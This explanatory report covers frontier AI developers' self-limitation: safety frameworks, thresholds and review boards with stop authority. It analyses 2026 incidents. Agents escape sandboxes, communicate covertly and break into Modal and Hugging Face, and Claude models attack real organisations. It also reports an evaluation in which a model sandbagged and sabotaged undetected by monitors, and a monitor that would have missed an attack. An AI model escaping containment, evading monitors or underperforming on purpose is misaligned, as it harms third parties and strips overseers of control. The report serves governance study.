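# How frontier AI developers limit themselves: review boards, release rules, pauses and professional codes

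## What it means for an AI developer to hold itself back

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Such a company could usually start a larger training run, let a model work with fewer checks, or release it some months sooner. Self-limitation, or restraint, is a developer's choice to forgo or delay something it could do and expects to gain from. Overreach is training, using or releasing a system beyond what the developer can show it understands and can keep safe. Both terms apply to training and internal use as well as release, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

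### The life of a model

Work on a model begins with pretraining. The developer takes a neural network, a huge mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and tunes the weights until the network predicts text and other data well. A training run can take months. The developer can hold back at this stage by not starting the run, keeping it smaller than the hardware allows, or leaving dangerous material, such as instructions for attacks, out of the training data.

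Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers use this method to turn a text predictor into an agent, a system that takes many steps on its own with tools such as a browser or a command line. A known weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to earn high scores in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which elaborate reward hacking became more frequent and was then reinforced by the training. A developer can hold back here by vetting the tasks, monitoring the model during the run, and stopping the run if warning signs appear.

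Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is released to the public. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so a developer that limits internal use works more slowly. It can limit which systems the model may access or how much research the model may do without supervision.

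Testers often switch off the public version's protections to learn what the underlying model can do. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. A developer may therefore have reason to put off running a dangerous test.

Release can mean an app, paid access for other companies' software, or publication of the weights. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, but nobody can take back weights that others have downloaded. Updates such as new training, new tools or a loosened filter can change the risk from a model that has already been released, and a developer that reviews a model only at launch will miss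 that change.

### Restraint, obedience and ordinary delay

A developer holds itself back when it chooses to give up something it could have had. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic staff found records suggesting that Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests. The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, although it regards them as a critical step towards releasing models. Legal compliance and commercial delays can look like restraint from outside, but they are different. A company that assesses the risk of losing control of its models because California's Senate Bill 53 requires it to is obeying the law. A company that finishes a model in March but launches it in May because it lacks the chips to serve customers is waiting for commercial reasons and gives up nothing it could have had.

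The law also has gaps, where only a developer's own restraint limits what it does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's rules may not cover the model at the centre of that incident, which OpenAI used only internally.

Motives are often mixed. A company that stops work after an accident is protecting both other people and its own reputation, and outsiders can seldom tell how much each motive mattered. The definition of restraint avoids this problem because it depends on what the company expected to gain and gave up, though that is also hard to establish. OpenAI describes its response to the incident as costly and as a delay to its frontier research, but its public summary gives no figures for the cost or the delay.

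It is hard to say when a developer has overreached, because it is unclear what it takes to "show" that a system is safe. In July 2026 a panel of scientists advising the United Nations found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, as Rudaw reported. If showing meant proving, all frontier work would count as overreach and the word would be useless. A weaker standard is workable. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal on who should control frontier systems, recommends that every claim that a system is safe come with a statement of what would prove it unsafe. A developer that has made such a statement overreaches if it carries on after that evidence appears, and one that never made a statement has no good way to answer a charge of overreach.

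### Three ways in which limits differ

A limit can concern outcomes or procedure. "No agent of ours will enter another company's systems without permission" is a limit on outcomes. OpenAI has had a procedural limit since the summer of 2026. Staff who receive the most severe kind of alert about a model must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Outcome limits directly cover what people care about, but often nobody can tell whether a company has kept one until it has failed. An inspector can check a procedure in advance, but staff may follow it faithfully and still get the bad outcome, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from an enclosure the company had tested and validated.

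Limits also differ in whether they depend on rivals. A conditional commitment binds a developer only if the others it specifies do the same. (A rule of the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y" is unconditional in this sense, since it depends on the model and not on competitors.) Rosenbacke and colleagues propose both kinds. They want each laboratory to publish who inside it can stop a system, without waiting for others to do so. Stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, much as a treaty waits for ratifications. They reason that a laboratory gives up little by publishing this information, while a company that halts training alone could lose years of work. However, the required number may never sign, and then no laboratory would be bound to stop.

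Limits also differ in whether they bind a company or can be revoked at will. A company can rewrite its published policy whenever it likes. A contract gives another party a claim against the company, and a statute adds penalties. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that even a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a laboratory facing an expensive stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. Still, revocable limits have an advantage, because knowledge of these systems changes quickly and a company bound to a badly chosen rule may spend its effort on the wrong danger.

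These distinctions cut across each other. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is procedural, unconditional and, as far as the company has said, revocable at will.

### Gains for the company, harm for others

Accidents are bad for business, but a company still needs limits because much of the damage may fall on others. Suppose a test is worth $100 million to a developer and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing an accident that costs the world $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million, twice the gain, so the test should not go ahead. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $20 million, and it can expect to profit from the test. It has a financial reason to stop only if it would bear more than half of the damage. Lawsuits, investigations and lost trust increase its share. Competition encourages it to go ahead, since a company that waits may fall behind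 one that does not. The probability of an accident is also a guess, usually made by people who work for the company that wants the result.

### The agents that left their test environments

In a real case from the summer of 2026, some of the harm from a developer's tests fell on other companies. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions from affecting the outside world. In many of these environments, OpenAI had given them no internet access and no way to contact one another, but they found ways to get both. OpenAI says that agents were leaving notes for each other in a shared internal service from 12 May, and that one reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed instances of both in late May.

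On 4 July the agents' activity took down the shared service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the notes. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

The agents were working on an evaluation of how well models can exploit flaws in software, and parts of it may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers outside. One broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and over the following days others got deep into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most already had the answer their task required but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader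 required more. The intrusion did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and a few wrote in their reasoning that the others' actions were unethical.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack came from. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. An alert inside OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation that linked the alert to the attack the next day, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. The known damage was modest, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face, which was still investigating, said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models.

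The failures between May and July matter more for the study of restraint than the break-in does. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's account suggests that communication also failed. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know that the message board existed, although another team had seen activity on it weeks before. The evaluations also had no automated monitoring, even though OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company calculates that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, but it suggests that earlier detection was feasible.

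By the standard set out above, the charge that OpenAI overreached is weak for the first weeks and fairly strong for July. In May, OpenAI had a sandbox it had tested, and the agents later escaped it partly through flaws nobody had known about. When OpenAI restarted the evaluations in July, someone in the company had already seen agents escape, and the models were again running with reduced safeguards.

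### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. The models had not needed to escape, because their internet connection was open. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. In its July statement, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It took some comfort from the newest of the three models, which had stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

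Further investigation contradicted much of that. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Its researchers also replayed the incidents from various points while changing the evidence the model saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop seemed partly due to luck, since it carried on in most replays. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misalignment, a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had published quickly in July to warn others. A developer's first account of its own accident, including OpenAI's, may therefore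 need later correction.

OpenAI disclosed a similar incident during a misconfigured test, also run by Irregular. One of its models exploited a real website because the site shared a name with the fictional target. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

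### Whose failure it was

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN-mandated Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the OpenAI case as a warning of one route to loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, without a human directing the individual steps. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it concludes that stopping these agents is no evidence that people could stop more capable ones.

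Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make a related complaint about the official inquiries, which by November included those by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They argue that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from managers' decisions and could give the company a defence.

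The critics are right that people let the agents out by choosing to run the tests with fewer safeguards, leave them unmonitored and restart them in July. The panel partly agrees. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives neglect of basic cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson. But the panel's more serious worry is that training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it, and identifying the responsible manager does not resolve that worry. Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident and found that the monitor would have missed it, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Even a manager with full authority to stop that run, and the intention to use it, would have received no alarm from that monitor.

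## Writing the limits down before they are reached

A manager can act on a warning only if someone has already decided what counts as one. Developers try to decide this in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities they watch for in their models and what they will do when a model has them. Frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Companies set thresholds early because the people who decide at the last moment have usually spent months on the model, want to release it and may have a rival close behind. Publishing the thresholds early also lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it later decides. The drawback is that developers must describe systems nobody has built yet.

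METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The current versions are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (26 May 2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were reaching the highest levels the document describes.

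### Choosing the harms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions an ability must meet to be fully tracked. A plausible route must lead from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. It must also be one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. The three categories that meet these conditions are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers those and adds nuclear and radiological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and misalignment.

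A short list lets a company test each danger thoroughly, but a rule that admits only measurable dangers leaves out those that researchers cannot yet measure. OpenAI put two abilities, acting alone over long periods and undermining safeguards, into a lower tier that it mainly studies. Both played a part when its agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. OpenAI had warned that a model good at both hacking and working alone might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Yet it required protection against such a model only for "large-scale internal deployment", which it never defined, so a reader cannot tell whether a test run counts.

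### Setting the thresholds

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the tools of 2021 offered, so the threshold doesn't rise as ordinary AI tools improve. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar threshold, which a model reached if it could "significantly help" people with basic scientific training to make and use biological weapons. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, to catch significant risks before they become severe.

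Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave the decision to judgement. A developer can instead set a numerical limit, such as a score on a standard test. METR found that xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, rely on numbers more than most. Outsiders can check whether a score has passed the limit, and a company cannot easily argue that it hasn't. But a test can stop being useful. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both of the tests it once used for the High level in cybersecurity, because its models were scoring near the maximum. It also dropped a biology test after some versions of a model worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable in the test's software.

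Developers can still use their judgement when a test stops working, but this gets harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February, on the page where it logs changes to its policy, that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

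Numbers can be ambiguous too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double the pace, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers. Version 3.1 specified the pace of improvement.

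Some thresholds are precise but can only be confirmed late. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that a new generation of model takes a fifth as long to produce as it did in 2024, sustained for several months. The acceleration will be months old before anyone can confirm it, so OpenAI pairs this sign with an earlier one, an AI research scientist better than any human.

### Leaving a margin for error

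Tests can miss what a model can do, and a model can improve between tests. Google DeepMind therefore sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. The gap, or safety buffer, should be wide enough that a model does not cross the critical level before the next full assessment. Setting the buffer requires forecasting how fast models will improve, and such forecasts are poor. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company conceded that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish one.

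Google DeepMind may also reset an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the threshold was set too low, but it lets a hurried team dismiss the warning.

A developer can build in caution by changing what it has to prove. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, and in biology it counts a refusal to answer as a correct answer. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, its GPT-6 Astra model scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, but 90% when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI put Astra in the High category for biology partly because of that result. The drawback of wide margins is that some models will have unnecessary safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users.

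### Naming the safeguards

A framework can list the protections required at a threshold, or it can require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. With a list, engineers can start building the protections early and an auditor can check them, but the list covers only the dangers its writers had in mind. A safety case can address the particular model and every known route to harm, but the company that wants to release the model writes it, and outsiders have nothing to examine until late in the process.

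OpenAI combines the two approaches. It requires specific practices, such as strict access limits and independent audits, to prevent theft of a model's weights. For other dangers, staff write a safeguards report describing how the harm could happen, the protections against each route, and the estimated remaining risk. They might argue that the model will not give malicious users the help they want, that monitors will catch those users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI gives examples of protections but warns against treating them as a checklist.

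Google DeepMind recommends levels of security for model weights and requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level, but says it may not decide on specific safeguards until then. Anthropic once relied on fixed packages of protections, but its 2026 policy rewrite introduced regular risk reports on all its deployed models and a published roadmap of safety goals. The case for fixing measures in advance is stronger for security than for other safeguards, because security measures take a long time to build and are useless after the weights are stolen.

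### When the safeguards are missing

If a model is rated High and the protections are not ready, OpenAI may keep training it but must not release it. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement is weak because a team can specify a safeguard long before building it. OpenAI partly closes this gap elsewhere in the framework by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

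Under its stated conditions, Google DeepMind may continue developing a model that has reached a critical level for misuse if the weights are secure enough. It needs the other safeguards only before external release. For models that can automate AI research, it also needs those safeguards before high-risk internal use. Security can count as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, as Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated that it is free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

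A reasonable argument against an automatic halt is that stopping all work on a model also stops the work that might make it safer. When OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, it moved safety research into the new environments first and left many other projects waiting. A framework could explicitly exempt safety work, which would be much narrower than leaving the whole decision open.

OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind has no such separate clause, but it counts the safeguards on other companies' models when it decides whether its own risk is acceptable, which makes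 the effect of competition harder for outsiders to spot.

### Who may change the text

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to adopt them. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI loosened an earlier limit when it issued version 2. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable protections.

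Anthropic's log shows both the benefit and the danger of making a policy easy to amend. The policy has gone through eight versions since 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. One change gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Another, in May 2025, altered a footnote so that a security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called that revision minor, and a reader could easily have missed it without the marked-up copy the company published alongside it.

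### The Astra case

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems in real use. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it.) The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called the threshold extremely high. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

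On the night of 6 August 2026, before the update was out, OpenAI finished several days of tests on its unreleased model Astra and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also says that OpenAI needs an approach broader than the current framework.

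OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in through another that it remembered. It then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

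OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser within 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the public version took Astra another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. The testing firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

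On a strict reading, this evidence falls short of the zero-day condition, which requires exploits of every severity in many hardened systems. The wording is loose enough that a company wanting to avoid the Critical designation could have cited Irregular's result and kept Astra at High. OpenAI took the cautious reading and designated the model Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). That choice was easier because OpenAI's rules permit the release of a Critical model once the safeguards are good enough.

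The safeguards had to cover malicious users and a model acting against instructions, which was a danger inside the company too. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and required the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. It also trained Astra to resist prompts that try to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of such requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI built another test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in. The predecessor, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none.

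OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The company judged that its safeguards, which included monitoring, sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. However, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed.

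The threshold gave OpenAI a reason to look for this ability, disclose it early and delay parts of its work. But version 2 of the framework describes safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI worked out safeguards for the Critical level as it went, judged them sufficient and released the model four weeks after its first warning. Outsiders could not check those safeguards against a standard set in advance, because the framework contained none.

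### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, is the fullest comparison of these documents. It grades twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets in an exemplary way, and firm promises score higher than discretionary ones.

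| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

G42 scored 24% and Meta 21%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The last row of the table is the most useful for anyone drafting a framework, because it shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score three times the median.

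Almost no company described a way to find dangers outside its chosen categories. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing a halt, and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight of the same twelve frameworks. The two findings are compatible, because METR recorded only whether a framework had such conditions, while SaferAI marked down those that left room for discretion.

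The scores need careful interpretation. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the study graded documents, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. The study also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, which the company has since replaced.

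### Recognising a weak framework

A reader can test a framework by choosing one dangerous ability and trying to predict, from the text alone, what the company would do if a model had it. The reader can't do this if the threshold depends on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no example or measure, or if the safeguards are still to be decided. A statement that the company may consider a pause where appropriate doesn't help either, because it is consistent with anything the company might do. Meta's framework does fairly well on this test, because Meta states that if a model reaches the critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk, "we will stop development".

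A rule for halting work should define the end of a halt as carefully as the start. OpenAI's Critical rule is clear about when a halt begins, but work can resume once the company has specified its own standard. A stronger clause would name the evidence needed to restart and someone outside the project who must accept it. References to competitors are another warning sign. Stelling and colleagues point out that if several companies measure their risk against one another's, all of their standards can weaken together.

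Vague wording is not always a sign of bad faith. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to promise little. Outside auditors who can see what a company does may make up for loose language, and SaferAI gave credit for such audits on some criteria. Without them, outsiders can rely only on the framework's text and its earlier versions. For example, the draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version, released in August 2025, left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

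## Deciding who can say no

A clear threshold in a safety framework does little good if the person who sees that a model has crossed it can only give advice. Stop authority is the power of a named person or body to halt training, internal use or release. A review board, which examines a step before the company takes it, may or may not have that power. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives limited stop authority to the staff who receive an alarm. Executives and boards make larger decisions, such as whether to release a model with known dangerous abilities, and the arrangements differ among the leading developers.

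Anyone who designs a review body must decide who sits on it, who appoints and pays the members, and what evidence they see. They must also decide whether the members only advise or have the final say, who can override them, and what record the members leave. A mistake on one of these points can undo good choices on the others, as when a committee has a full veto but learns of a release only after it happens.

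### OpenAI's advisers and its committee

OpenAI's main internal reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints from several departments. The group studies test results and safeguards, judges how much risk remains and recommends what to do, but it cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk is left.

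OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or block a release, even when the model is within the framework's limits. Its present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, could have challenged the change, and OpenAI agreed to conditions with both. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

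These powers are strong on paper, but there are doubts about the people who hold them. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, considers the Foundation's directors hardly more constrained than the board that fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. On this account, Altman chose the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. The agreement with Delaware requires at least two who do not. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays to a release, but declined to say whether it had ever halted one.

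### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026) gives the final decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They approve each risk report and make the "ultimate determination" on any training or release plans that follow from it. The officer, a member of staff, also checks major contracts against the policy and interprets its wording. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

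In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, who, like chief executive Dario Amodei, is one of its seven co-founders. Each founder owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion at that price. People with this much at stake may still judge well, and they know the technology, but nobody designing a review from scratch would require only their signatures.

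The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. But both must approve the risk report if an argument about marginal risk, the risk one developer's system adds to what rivals' systems already impose, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This gives outsiders a say when competition is most likely to distort the company's judgement. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the role was major, and a report that rests on other grounds needs only the two executives' signatures.

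### Anthropic's Trust

The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In October 2026 it had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic promises in the filing that the Trust will have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which is a fair description given the trustees' published careers.

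Accounts differ on what the Trust can stop. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can halt company decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a weaker power, the right to be notified of certain actions. This notice is presumably meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors, as loops suggests in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). One such action is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Outside the marginal-risk rule, then, the Trust has no direct veto over a release. It would have to persuade or replace the directors it elected, and the launch might happen first. Two of those directors, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

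It is also unclear who can overrule the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders apparently can, and that Anthropic has never shown otherwise. Shortly before the share sale, loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The sale then gave the founders one share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. That share lapses once fewer than three founders remain in the entity that holds it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees join them, which would let executives override the body meant to check them.

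A trustee who might later want a job at the company also has a reason to be agreeable. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee, but a compulsory gap of a year or two between the roles would weaken that incentive for any trustee.

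### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by senior executives, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable future systems. Under the company's 2025 framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, staff had to draw up a response plan and have it approved by an appropriate governance body, such as one of these councils. This power to approve is stronger than the advisory role of OpenAI's internal group. But the framework did not specify which body would decide, how its members would vote, or whether Google's executives could overrule them.

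### What would count as control

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, offers a standard for judging all these arrangements. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use that ability. The proposal covers only this institutional control and assumes that engineers have already achieved technical control, which is the ability to monitor and shut down the system.

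By this definition, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can detect and challenge but does not have control. Anthropic's Trust has authority over directors, but it may not have time to use it if it learns of a decision afterwards. Outside evaluators can look and warn. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. They seem to have overlooked the powers of OpenAI's committee, though that committee is only partly outside the company because company directors sit on it.

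They accept a developer's statement of who can stop a system only if it contains four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, since a committee or job title is not enough
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will take effect
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or else an honest admission that neither has happened

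Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer counting changed decisions to counting stops, because frequent stops may result from either alert reviewers or careless earlier work. OpenAI's committee has a chair and a start date, but it doesn't meet the last requirement because Kolter refused to say whether it had halted a release, when even answering "never" would have been enough.

### A name on every decision

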